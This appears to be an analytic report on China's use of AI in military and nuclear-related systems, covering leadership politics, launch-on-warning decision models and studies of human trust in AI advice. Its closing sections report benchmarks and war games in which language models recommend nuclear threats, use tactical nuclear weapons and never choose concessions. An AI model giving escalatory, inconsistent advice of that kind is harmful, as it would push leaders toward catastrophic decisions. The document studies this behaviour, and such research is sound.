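However, Chinese leaders also overruled technical advice before Xi. In 1964, Mao Zedong could test the first nuclear device as soon as it was ready or wait until China was closer to having a usable weapon. Waiting made more technical sense, because a test would reveal the program before China could defend itself with it. Mao chose to test early because he thought the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people". The main change under Xi is therefore that experts have fewer chances to make their case and risk more when they do.

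The July study session is consistent with this but adds little to Zhao's evidence. The lecturer came from a CMC planning office and was not a scientist, but a military planner is a natural choice for a lecture on military modernization. AI specialists may also have better access than nuclear scientists because Xi wants what they can build. An engineer who explains why a model fails in combat tests is helping to meet Xi's goals, not opposing them like an arms controller who argues for fewer missiles.

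### Which institutions might disagree?

China's institutions have different reasons to care about military AI. The table's last column is a judgment based mainly on Zhao's account and on who controls the weapons.

| Institution | What it controls or gains | Public emphasis | Likely influence on AI in nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Wording of diplomatic texts | Human control; rules made at the UN | Small |
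| Rocket Force, navy and air force | Nuclear weapons and their crews; larger budgets | Readiness to fight and win | Large, especially over details |
| Military academies | Doctrine and officer training | Faster operations; people keep the launch decision | Moderate |
| Defense industry | Designs and contracts | Better sensors, guidance and data processing | Growing |
| Civilian experts | Advice and unofficial talks with foreigners | Risks of error and escalation | Shrinking |

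There is little evidence that the Foreign Ministry advocates restraint while the PLA opposes it. Zhao found that senior Chinese officials increasingly wanted Washington to improve political relations before the two countries discussed nuclear risks. Those who still valued such talks for their own sake were mostly nuclear experts. Diplomats might privately agree with them, but no public record shows the ministry pressing the PLA to limit its use of AI.

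The ministry may not know enough to object. When foreign researchers revealed the silos, Chinese state media claimed they were windmills, and the government at first declined to comment. Officials later denied a significant expansion and said China was modernizing its arsenal for "reliability and safety". The people who spoke for China either didn't know what the Rocket Force was building or weren't allowed to discuss it, and in both cases they were in a poor position to negotiate limits on it.

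The nuclear services also have their own interests. Zhao notes that more parts of the PLA and the arms industry benefit from a larger nuclear program because China has nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The navy might want AI to help its submarines avoid detection, while the Rocket Force might want it for warning and for moving launchers. The services could argue over money even if every commander agreed on the principle of human control.

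Within the PLA, writers differ most clearly over how much to trust the technology, and they disagree more within institutions than between them. Some military authors have promoted faster warning systems, while others have complained about bad data or rejected automated retaliation. None of the PLA writers described so far argues that a machine should make the launch decision, so on that question they agree with the diplomats.

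### How can the gap between diplomats and officers be explained?

Chinese diplomats call for caution and human control of military AI, while officers write more about speed and victory. Their jobs explain part of the difference. More broadly, the leadership may be divided, it may assign different messages to different institutions, or it may have a single policy that keeps nuclear launch decisions with people and leaves other military uses of AI open.

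Disagreement over military AI is very likely among China's experts and engineers, but only possible among its top leaders. Civilian experts objected to the silos, but they were advisers. If Tang is right, Zhang Youxia resisted Xi over the pace of military modernization, including training schedules. That reported dispute was not about AI, though it suggests that a dispute over AI would not be surprising.

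Xi and Zhang Shengmin are the only members of the CMC, and Zhang owes his recent promotions to Xi, so hardly anyone left in the nuclear chain of command has the standing to oppose Xi. For now, a division is more likely to consist of officers who delay, exaggerate or hide problems than of a rival group with its own policy.

A division of labor would mean leaders agree that diplomats should reassure foreigners while the PLA builds what it wants. Xi's choice of words fits this well. He spoke to Trump about human control, but as far as Xinhua reported, he didn't mention it when he addressed the Politburo on military modernization. Beijing would also benefit if talk of caution persuaded Washington to slow down.

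One problem with this explanation is that Chinese authors also reject automatic launch when they write for each other. A Chinese-language *PLA Daily* article for soldiers cited old false alarms, and its writer had little reason to try to deceive Washington. The Party also has its own motive for keeping the launch decision with Xi, so that part of the diplomatic message is probably sincere. A second problem is that the strategy requires coordination, and the confused response to the discovery of the silos suggests that Beijing doesn't always prepare its diplomats for what the military is doing.

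The remaining explanation is that diplomats and officers are describing different parts of the same policy. On this reading, Xi keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the PLA may use AI for everything else if it improves combat capability and doesn't weaken the Party's control. This would explain why China accepted the narrow sentence on launch decisions in Lima two months after declining to endorse the broader text from Seoul. It also fits the July speech, in which Xi asked for both more AI and more obedience.

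This explanation fits the public evidence best, without assuming a hidden quarrel or a deception. But no Chinese document states such a policy, so outsiders have to infer its second half from what the government has not restricted. Leaders may have decided to leave missile warning open to AI, or they may never have discussed it, and outsiders cannot tell which. Zhao's warning against assuming that Chinese nuclear policy is coherent applies here. Leaders who had not considered the matter might be easier to persuade than leaders who had made a deliberate choice.

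More than one of the explanations can also be true at once. Xi could have a single policy on launch decisions and still let diplomats make it sound broader than it is. Engineers could agree that a person must order a launch but disagree strongly about whether software should filter the warning that person receives.

### What evidence would tell these explanations apart?

More speeches about human control would not help much to decide between the three explanations, because all three predict such speeches. It would be more useful to know what officers hear from their superiors, or what happens when a diplomatic promise would limit a military project.

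| Evidence | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| PLA rules that require a person to order a launch but set no such limit on warning software | One policy |
| Instructions telling officers that promises to foreigners don't apply to their work | Division of labor |
| A diplomatic offer on missile warning that Beijing withdraws after the PLA objects | Real disagreement |
| Internal records showing that the CMC never considered AI in missile warning | None of the three; poor coordination |

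PLA rules on nuclear command are secret, so the talks on AI that Xi and Trump agreed to in 2026 may offer the best chance of new evidence. If uniformed officers attended and repeated the Lima statement on human control in their own words, the promise would look more like military policy and less like a message for foreigners. If the Foreign Ministry sent only diplomats who couldn't answer questions about warning systems, that could reflect either a division of labor or ignorance. American negotiators could learn more by asking whether a person must confirm a missile warning than by requesting another statement about human control, though Beijing might refuse to answer simply to keep its procedures secret.

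Xi is also likely to choose a new CMC around the 2027 Party congress. If he appoints officers who have worked on AI or nuclear command, outsiders might finally learn from their earlier articles and speeches what someone close to the launch decision thinks. If he chooses more discipline officers, outsiders would learn more about his concern for loyalty than about his plans for AI.

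## How far has China put AI into nuclear-related systems?

Chinese leaders say little about AI in their nuclear forces, but what the country buys and builds offers some evidence of what they want. Foreigners can observe expensive equipment such as missile silos and warning satellites, but they have to rely on contracts, company brochures and news reports to learn what software it runs. These sources describe AI in many Chinese conventional systems and suggest that it may be in some missiles and bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. None of them shows AI advising on a nuclear launch.

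### SIPRI's survey of Chinese systems

Saalman's February 2026 survey for SIPRI has the fullest list on this question. She relied mostly on technical papers, industry reports and the press. Her summary is more definite than the evidence behind it. She writes there that China "has integrated" precision guidance and maneuverability into the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, but in the main text she writes only that AI "has the potential" to improve the guidance of China's missiles.

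The DF-26 can attack ships, and pattern-recognition software could help it hit a moving one. It is reasonable to guess that Chinese engineers would want such software, but that guess isn't evidence that they have installed it.

A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket and steers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, so onboard AI is more useful in it than in a warhead that simply falls. Saalman considers the DF-27 missile, which reportedly carries a glide vehicle, a "prime candidate" for AI. The most concrete project she cites is at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy, where researchers reportedly used AI to predict a glide vehicle's course. Such predictions mainly help a defender track or intercept the weapon, so the project is better evidence about AI in Chinese warning and missile defense than in Chinese missiles.

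The evidence on radars and early warning is weaker than the summary suggests. In 2015 the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation began work on recognizing targets with deep learning and on combining data from several radars. Saalman's source is a newspaper article about AI in missiles, so these may not be warning radars. The "early warning platform" in the survey detects cyber threats, not missiles. The PLA ordered it from the company EverSec in November 2020.

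Saalman writes that the H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", such as software that combines sensor data and helps crews make quick decisions. For this she cites only a 2025 article about the H-20, a stealth bomber, on the website 19FortyFive.

The claims about satellites are more specific. In April 2022 China reportedly equipped Jilin-1, a commercial Earth observation satellite, with AI that identified small objects with 95 percent precision. If "precision" has its usual technical meaning, about one in 20 identifications was wrong, and the figure doesn't show how many objects the AI missed. That may be reliable enough for an analyst who can check a suspected ship against the next image, but it would be far too unreliable for missile warning.

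Saalman also reports that an AI-powered satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022. She says details emerged in May 2024 of another satellite, Taijing-4 03, photographing the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. She cites the same *Asia Times* article for both, but it is dated April 2022, so the citation or the dates must be wrong.

China has uncrewed aircraft and vessels, but it is unclear how much they can do by themselves. The BZK-005, a reconnaissance drone, has patrolled the East China Sea. The GJ-11 is a combat drone that could use AI to fly more independently. A state shipbuilder has developed the JARI, a small uncrewed warship also intended for export. Chinese suppliers are developing underwater drones, including one that can apparently dive to 100 meters and tow a sonar. In 2020 the navy gave an ocean-mapping contract to a company whose sonar equipment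 might also detect submarines.

Most of the contracts in the survey come from one CSET study published in 2021, and nearly all those with a known date are from 2020. They show that the PLA was buying AI for satellites and drones before today's language models existed, but they are a poor guide to what the PLA has now.

### Which of these systems are nuclear?

Saalman groups the systems by what AI might do for them. The table below sorts the main ones by whether they carry nuclear weapons.

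| Role | System | Reported or suggested use of AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | JL-2 and JL-3 submarine-launched missiles | None | Absent from Chinese discussions of AI |
| Probably nuclear | Glide vehicle that flew through low orbit in a 2021 test | Steering and avoiding interceptors | Inference from its task |
| Dual-capable | DF-26 missile | Recognizing moving ships | Inference from its task |
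| Dual-capable | DF-ZF glide vehicle | Steering and avoiding interceptors | Inference from its task |
| Dual-capable | H-6N and H-20 bombers | Combining sensor data and advising crews | One press article |
| Possibly dual-capable | CJ-10 cruise missile | Better maneuvering and targeting | Tentative; its nuclear role is also uncertain |
| Conventional | Jilin-1 and Taijing-4 03 satellites | Identifying ships and other objects | Press reports with doubtful dates |
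| Conventional | BZK-005 and GJ-11 drones | Flying with less human control | Known aircraft, little about software |
| Conventional | JARI and underwater drones | Navigating and searching | Makers' descriptions and contracts |

The evidence of AI use gets weaker as the systems get closer to nuclear weapons. Submarine-launched missiles are the clearest case. Saalman found no Chinese discussion of AI in either the JL-2 or the longer-range JL-3, although both missiles are well known abroad. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the missile that flew more than 7,200 kilometers in China's July 2026 submarine test is believed to have been a JL-2, and the Pentagon estimates that the JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on patrol.

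The conventional systems could still affect nuclear forces. For example, Chinese planners have allegedly pursued a network of underwater sensors and drones, known as the "Underwater Great Wall", which might find American submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

### Why is so little of the evidence about launch decisions?

Secrecy is one reason, since a company can advertise a drone to foreign customers but not software for China's nuclear command posts. The shortage of nuclear training data and the Party's wish to keep the launch decision with its leader also make AI less attractive in those posts than in satellites or drones.

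If secrecy is the main reason, the PLA may have nuclear planning software that outsiders don't know about, but it may have none if the other reasons matter more. The public record would look much the same either way.

The systems that come closest to decision-making are war games and language models. DataExa, a PLA supplier, has built an AI war-gaming simulator called AlphaWar. A team at the PLA's Information Engineering University reportedly runs simulations to help people make decisions and to improve the machine's knowledge of combat. Military researchers have also connected an experimental AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. In March 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models for non-combat support.

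Saalman's account of these projects doesn't show that anyone has connected them to nuclear forces. But an officer who learns to plan a conventional campaign with such a tool might later want one for nuclear options.

Researchers at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads, have also used deep learning to simulate debris from extremely fast collisions. The academy's graduate school held a seminar on AI in materials science in 2023. This kind of work could help engineers understand or maintain a warhead, and it also has civilian uses. It doesn't directly affect how quickly leaders would have to decide in a crisis.

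### How does the Pentagon assess China's early warning?

The strongest evidence of change in China's nuclear posture concerns sensors and missiles and does not explicitly mention AI. Much of it comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), which mainly covers 2024. The department judges that China "probably made progress" that year toward an early warning counterstrike, which is similar to launch on warning, and will likely keep training for it for the rest of the decade.

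According to the department, China launched two more satellites in 2024 and early 2025 that likely carry infrared sensors for detecting missile launches. The Chinese name of their series means "communications technology test", so their missile-warning role is an American inference. China's ground radars, which would probably confirm a satellite's alert, can detect missiles thousands of kilometers away.

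Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite alert would use up much of the available time. An intercontinental missile would arrive about 25 minutes after the satellite alert. It travels roughly 6 or 7 kilometers a second, so if a radar first detected it 4,000 kilometers away, about ten minutes would remain. Software that matched the two signals immediately could save some time, but the radar still wouldn't detect the missile any sooner.

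The department takes the PLA's rapid test launches in December 2024 as a sign that China can fire many missiles from silos before an attack arrives. It also thinks the missiles already in the new silos are "very likely" meant for this.

The department doesn't mention AI in its account of China's nuclear forces. China wouldn't necessarily need AI for missile warning, since the United States and the Soviet Union built warning systems decades before modern machine learning. Progress toward launch on warning therefore isn't evidence that China has put AI into its warning system, though it does give the PLA a stronger reason to want AI there.

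This is an assessment by a rival government. The department plans for a possible war with China and asks Congress for money to prepare for one, so it has an interest in describing the threat as serious. It also uses secret intelligence that readers can't check. However, it has underestimated China's nuclear buildup before. In 2020 it put China's warhead stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double within a decade, but it later estimated that the stockpile had roughly tripled by 2024.

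Some of the department's other numbers are hard to reconcile. It reports more than 359 Chinese surveillance satellites in January 2024 and 67 launches during that year, which would make about 426, but it puts the new total at more than 500. The two totals may use different definitions. The department does support SIPRI on one important point by reporting that the PLA is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit. These systems watch ships, aircraft and bases, which is a different task from detecting a missile launch.

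### Missiles that evade defenses, and the chips to train them

Stanciuc, summarizing the *New York Times* review, writes that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defenses. This is the most direct report of AI work on the missiles themselves, though it is second-hand and a test may never lead to a weapon in service. The report is consistent with the government's 2025 white paper, which lists "missile penetration" among the capabilities China wants for its nuclear forces.

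A missile that tries to evade an interceptor has to time its turns well. If it turns too early, the interceptor can correct its course, and if it turns too late, it can't get out of the way. Each turn also slows the missile, so it can't keep swerving until it arrives. Engineers could train a program to time the turns by letting a simulated missile face simulated interceptors many thousands of times. China's knowledge of American interceptors, whose real performance is secret, would limit how well the program worked.

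Once the missile is in flight, the program would have to act on its own, because there would be no time to ask anyone. This doesn't conflict with Xi's promise in Lima, since a person would already have decided to launch. The larger danger would be a mistake that sent the weapon somewhere its commanders had not intended.

Training such programs takes computing power. According to Stanciuc, a US commission said in November 2026 that China's military was seeking the most advanced chips made by the American company Nvidia. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, told the *New York Times* that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese worries about AI and nuclear weapons.

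The PLA's attempt to get these chips suggests that it wants more computing power than it can easily obtain at home, but doesn't show how it would use that power. Nvidia's most powerful chips go into data centers, where they could train a missile's guidance program, analyze satellite images, or run a language model that writes logistics reports. The missile itself would carry a much smaller chip that can survive heat and vibration. The attempt also doesn't show that the PLA obtained the chips, and the commission, like the Pentagon, belongs to a rival government.

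### Can the PLA use complex systems well?

Some American officials think China is adopting AI faster than they expected. *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks Risk Eroding Key U.S. Military* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees. Rounds said in December that China had built its own version of an American network for sharing targets among distant forces, and that in the past year China had added AI to it "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined".

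Such a network could direct the DF-26, so it is relevant to nuclear forces even if it is intended for conventional use. Rounds may have seen secret intelligence, but the quoted remark doesn't identify a specific weapon or test. As a senator who wants more money for American forces in the Pacific, he also has reason to stress Chinese progress.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) are more skeptical in *Peace Disease*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. They accept that China's equipment and skills have improved in almost every area, but they doubt that China could use all its equipment well in a major war. They interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines who had dealt with the PLA directly.

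One weakness is dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and attacking targets that are not in the original plan, then checking the result. AI that spots ships from space should help, but the image still has to reach the right headquarters, and someone there has to approve the strike while the ship is moving. Jones and colleagues expect disagreement and delay because commanders share authority with political officers. They also expect the services to have trouble fighting together.

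These problems matter less for nuclear retaliation because planners can choose fixed targets years ahead and the launch order probably bypasses the joint commanders. A force that is bad at improvising might still carry out a prepared nuclear plan.

Corruption is a more serious problem for nuclear forces. Jones and colleagues list defective weapons, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. The U.S. Department of Defense reports malfunctioning lids on some missile silos, which could prevent a missile from launching in time even if leaders decided quickly. He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the CMC, complained in March 2024 about poor equipment and false reports to its leaders. A program trained on false maintenance records could predict that a broken missile will work.

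The PLA also lacks combat experience, which is one reason Chinese experts complain of too little combat data. CSIS judges that the PLA performed "relatively poorly" in its last major war, against Vietnam nearly 50 years ago. Ma (2026) adds in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* that even the PLA's training lacks the "smell of gunpowder".

Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses because they think most studies dwell on Chinese strengths. Their findings can be compatible with the senator's remark, since China may be connecting AI to its targeting networks very quickly and still be unprepared to use those networks under attack.

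The CSIS report also recommends that American forces "aggressively" attack the PLA's classified and unclassified networks in a war to confuse its commanders. If the PLA's theater headquarters collect missile warning data, as outside researchers believe, such attacks could keep Beijing from detecting a nuclear strike or make it think one was coming. Chinese analysts who fear cyberattacks on nuclear command can now cite a mainstream American proposal. The proposal also gives the PLA a practical reason to use AI to defend its networks.

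### Does the buildup suggest ambition or caution?

A leadership that cared only about surviving a first strike would want good warning, secure communications and missiles that can get through defenses. It would have less use for AI that tracks American aircraft carriers or underwater drones that could hunt American submarines. These systems suggest that China's leaders want to win a conventional war near China's coast, although Beijing might well call that defensive too.

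The DF-26 missile also suggests that China wants more nuclear options. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and considers the DF-26 well suited to carrying them. With accurate guidance, China could threaten limited nuclear strikes on military targets as well as retaliation against cities. AI might improve that guidance, but nobody has shown that the DF-26 uses AI.

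Using AI to help missiles evade defenses is consistent with either a cautious leadership or a coercive one. A cautious leader should like it because it strengthens retaliation without adding pressure to decide quickly. It also supports Zhang's view that China is responding to American counterforce and missile defenses. But a leader who wanted to coerce other countries would also find such missiles useful.

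China still appears to keep most of its warheads away from its missiles, which suggests some caution about nuclear weapons, but there is little direct evidence that it is cautious about AI. Outsiders have found no AI in launch decisions or submarine-launched missiles, and that could reflect restraint, secrecy or a lack of interest. The record of what China has bought is also dated, since the PLA signed many of the known contracts in 2020 and most of the officers then on the CMC have since left it.

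Public evidence suggests that China's leaders are ambitious about AI in conventional war, while their nuclear buildup could reflect either ambition or fear of an American attack. Early warning is the hardest part to classify, because a leader who fears losing the silos in a first strike has good reason to build it, but relying on it would mean accepting the risk of a false alarm.

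## What would leaders' attitudes to risk change in nuclear planning?

When a warning system reports incoming missiles, a leader can err by launching when nobody has attacked or by holding back while a real attack destroys the country's missiles. How bad the leader considers each mistake affects decisions that planners must make years before a crisis, including how sensitive to make the sensors, who will draw up the options, and who may order a launch if the leader dies.

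### How sure does a leader need to be?

F is the loss from a mistaken launch, and M is the loss that waiting adds in a real attack, beyond the terrible damage the attack does either way. If the probability of a real attack is p, launching has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected loss of p × M. Launching has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F/(F + M).

That fraction is the leader's threshold. A leader who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 50 percent. One who thinks a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as the other mistake has a threshold of 90 percent and will wait unless an attack is very likely.

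Researchers have used similar reasoning before. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* weighs acting on a possible attack against doing nothing, and *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses the lead-up to Pearl Harbor to study when an analyst should alert national leaders. No leader would do this calculation in a crisis, and nobody can put a figure on the loss of a city. But the model is useful because it separates how likely an attack is, which AI might help estimate, from how sure a leader needs to be before acting, which depends partly on temperament.

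The numbers in this example are invented. At a tense moment, the chance that the United States has launched a nuclear attack is 1 percent. China's sensors catch 95 percent of real attacks. When there is no attack, the older software still reports an attack 2 percent of the time, while new AI software does so 0.2 percent of the time. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 such moments.

| | Older software | AI software |
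|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Real attacks detected | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 198 | 20 |
| Chance that a given warning is real | 32% | 83% |

With the older software, both leaders wait after a warning because it is more likely to be false than real. With the AI software, the leader with the 50 percent threshold launches, while the leader with the 90 percent threshold still waits. The first leader's mistaken launches rise from none to 20, even though the software is much more accurate and the leader's attitude to risk hasn't changed. But this leader also now launches in time in 95 of the 100 real attacks.

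If an opponent's deception pushes the false-alarm rate back up to 2 percent and nobody in Beijing notices, the first leader still believes that a warning is 83 percent likely to be real, when the true figure is 32 percent. That leader launches by mistake 198 times instead of 20, while the second leader waits in both cases. Washington would have little reason to provoke a Chinese launch on purpose, but a third party might have one, and American jamming or decoys meant for a conventional war could provoke a launch by accident.

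The leader's estimate of the chance of an attack before any warning arrives matters as much as the software. If a political crisis raises that estimate from 1 to 10 percent, a warning from the older software is 84 percent likely to be real. A warning from the AI software is 98 percent likely to be real, which is enough for both leaders to launch. AI that doesn't process radar data could therefore still affect the decision, for instance by summarizing intelligence reports in a way that makes an attack seem more likely.

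### Why doesn't posture reveal a leader's attitude?

M depends on how many missiles would survive an attack, as well as on the leader. If most would survive, the leader could retaliate the next day and would lose little by waiting, but if almost none would, waiting could mean losing the ability to retaliate at all. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two imaginary leaders, the bolder of whom worries less about a mistaken launch.

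| Leader and force | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader, vulnerable force | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Cautious leader, survivable force | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Bolder leader, vulnerable force | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Bolder leader, survivable force | 30 | 10 | 75% |

A cautious leader with a vulnerable force would launch on weaker evidence than a bolder leader with a survivable one. An observer who knew only which country was readier to launch would mistake the cautious leader for the bolder one.

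If Chinese leaders believe that American AI can find their missiles, M rises and the threshold falls, even if they fear a mistaken launch as much as before. Su and colleagues likewise expect that doubts about its own second-strike capability may push a country toward launch on warning.

In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue the opposite for the United States. They simulated Russian attacks on 400 American missile silos, assuming that every Russian weapon worked. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead aimed at each silo, and about 102 survived even an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles. The United States would also have roughly 1,000 warheads on submarines.

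Montoya and Kemp conclude that the United States gains nothing by being ready to launch before incoming missiles hit. A president would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so this readiness makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. Their argument assumes that the president and the command system survive. Their numbers also don't apply to China, whose silos may be weaker and whose submarine force is much smaller.

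China's new silos may nevertheless make its force more survivable, even if China doesn't plan to launch early. China probably has warheads for only about half of the 320 silos. An attacker who couldn't tell which silos were armed would have to aim at all of them, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo. A cautious leader could build silos for this reason, though a leader who wanted to launch on warning could build the same ones.

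American history shows that a country's nuclear posture can mislead observers about its leaders' attitudes to risk. According to Montoya and Kemp, George W. Bush and Barack Obama both called for severely reducing or eliminating the capacity to launch on warning because the risks were unacceptable, but the policy survived both presidencies. Records published by the National Security Archive (2019), including a critique by White House adviser William Odom, show that successive administrations kept the option despite such objections.

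Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and command chain reveal more about its changing doctrine than its number of warheads does. Studying them is a good way to find out what the PLA is preparing to do, but it can't show how much evidence Xi would want before ordering a launch.

### Launch on warning

Even a leader who never intended to launch on warning could use warning satellites, because twenty-five minutes is enough time to drive some missile trucks out of their garrisons and get commanders into a bunker. The two leaders in the example would differ more over where to keep warheads. The one with the 50 percent threshold would want them on the silo missiles, ready to launch, while the one with the 90 percent threshold could keep them in storage as long as enough other weapons would survive.

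The leader with the 90 percent threshold would also want separate reports from the satellites and the radars, while the other leader might let AI combine them into one result to save a few minutes.

Two American false alarms show why combining sensor data can be dangerous. In November 1979, someone left a training tape in the warning system, which showed 250 and later 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way. In June 1980, a faulty chip made screens show 200 incoming missiles instead of 000. Montoya and Kemp point out that such errors can make an alarm appear confirmed by several sensors. An error in AI that merges sensor data could do the same.

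Xi's own threshold might not determine how the system works, because engineers choose its settings long before a crisis. If Saalman is right that Chinese analysts worry mainly about missed attacks, engineers may set the alarm to go off on weak evidence. Xi could allow for that if he knew how often the system was wrong, but not if he saw only a confidence figure on a screen. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could change how American warning systems process, verify and present information. Presentation may matter most when a leader has no time to look at anything else.

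### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

The threshold model assumes that leaders weigh a machine's warning instead of simply obeying it. Many specialists, like Shanahan, doubt this. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expect operators to defer to advice that looks more precise and neutral than their own judgment. Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets support this fear less than one might expect.

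*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries, including China.

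In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often, in about 45 percent of trials, though some people may simply have been confident in their first answer. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public would switch to its answer. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference.

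A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel also found that they were reluctant to follow an AI system for choosing targets, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers had rebuilt a real system for the study (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with two colleagues. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

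The Israeli finding that people are most skeptical when the stakes are high may not hold for nuclear warnings, because waiting is also dangerous. If it did hold, a nuclear warning would make people more skeptical than anything else. But an officer who refuses to bomb a house can usually wait for better information, while a leader who doubts a missile warning may lose the country's own missiles in the attack.

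Neither experiment tested Chinese officers or a decision to use nuclear weapons. Cadets also face no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft in a survey.

Less reassuringly, the West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser is usually sensible, but an opponent would exploit the same trust to deceive the leader with the 50 percent threshold, who trusts the software because it passed its tests before the opponent learned to fool it. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors of overreliance when their automated assistant was consistently accurate. Software that reduced false alarms tenfold might therefore make people less likely to notice the remaining ones.

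Rejecting a machine's correct output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. A Chinese leader who already expected an American attack could similarly dismiss software that correctly showed nothing unusual.

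Kahn and colleagues also dispute the early reports about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system that Ding and Jiang cite as an example of people handing decisions to a machine. They think the claim that operators had only seconds to judge each target was probably inaccurate. In their view, Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, the commanders set that level in advance, and their attitude to risk mattered more than the operators' trust in the machine.

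### Who should write the list of options?

A leader who has decided that an attack is real must still choose a response. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out creative human solutions. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that such tools may push leaders toward aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

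*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of language models on such questions. The researchers gave eight models, four of them Chinese, 151 scenarios written by experts and asked what a named country should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either kind of force. The researchers asked every question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

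Fewer than 2 percent of the models' answers about escalation recommended using nuclear weapons, but 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model, recommended nuclear threats. The answers also often changed when the same question was repeated.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
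| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

The four models named in the table are Chinese, and the PLA or its researchers have reportedly used versions of two of them, DeepSeek and ERNIE. DeepSeek was the least consistent of the eight models in escalation scenarios, while ERNIE chose nuclear options least often. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to its behavior.

For a nuclear planner, the inconsistency of DeepSeek's answers may be a bigger problem than their average. An officer who asked DeepSeek once might give the leader a plan that included a nuclear threat, when the same model would have left the threat out a minute later. Asking several times would reveal this, but consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious. Google's Gemini gave the same answer all five times in 72 percent of cases, more than any other model, and also recommended nuclear use most often.

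DeepSeek also chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. A staff officer who describes a crisis to the model could therefore influence its advice without meaning to.

The country the models were advising made a larger difference. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States, with China just below the United Kingdom. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned no first use. By contrast, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which models were especially aggressive when they played the United States. The earlier benchmark used different models and questions, so it would be unwise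 to conclude that language models favor restraint for any particular country.

Payne (2026) got much more alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London study that Jiang cites. Three American models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 95 percent of games, which may be the source of the figure Jiang gives for choosing nuclear weapons. Tactical nuclear weapons were actually used in 64 to 86 percent of a model's games, depending on the model. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

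One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not be the only cause. The deadlines also limited the number of turns left to avoid defeat, which is different from having minutes to check a missile warning. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because random accidents built into the simulation made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

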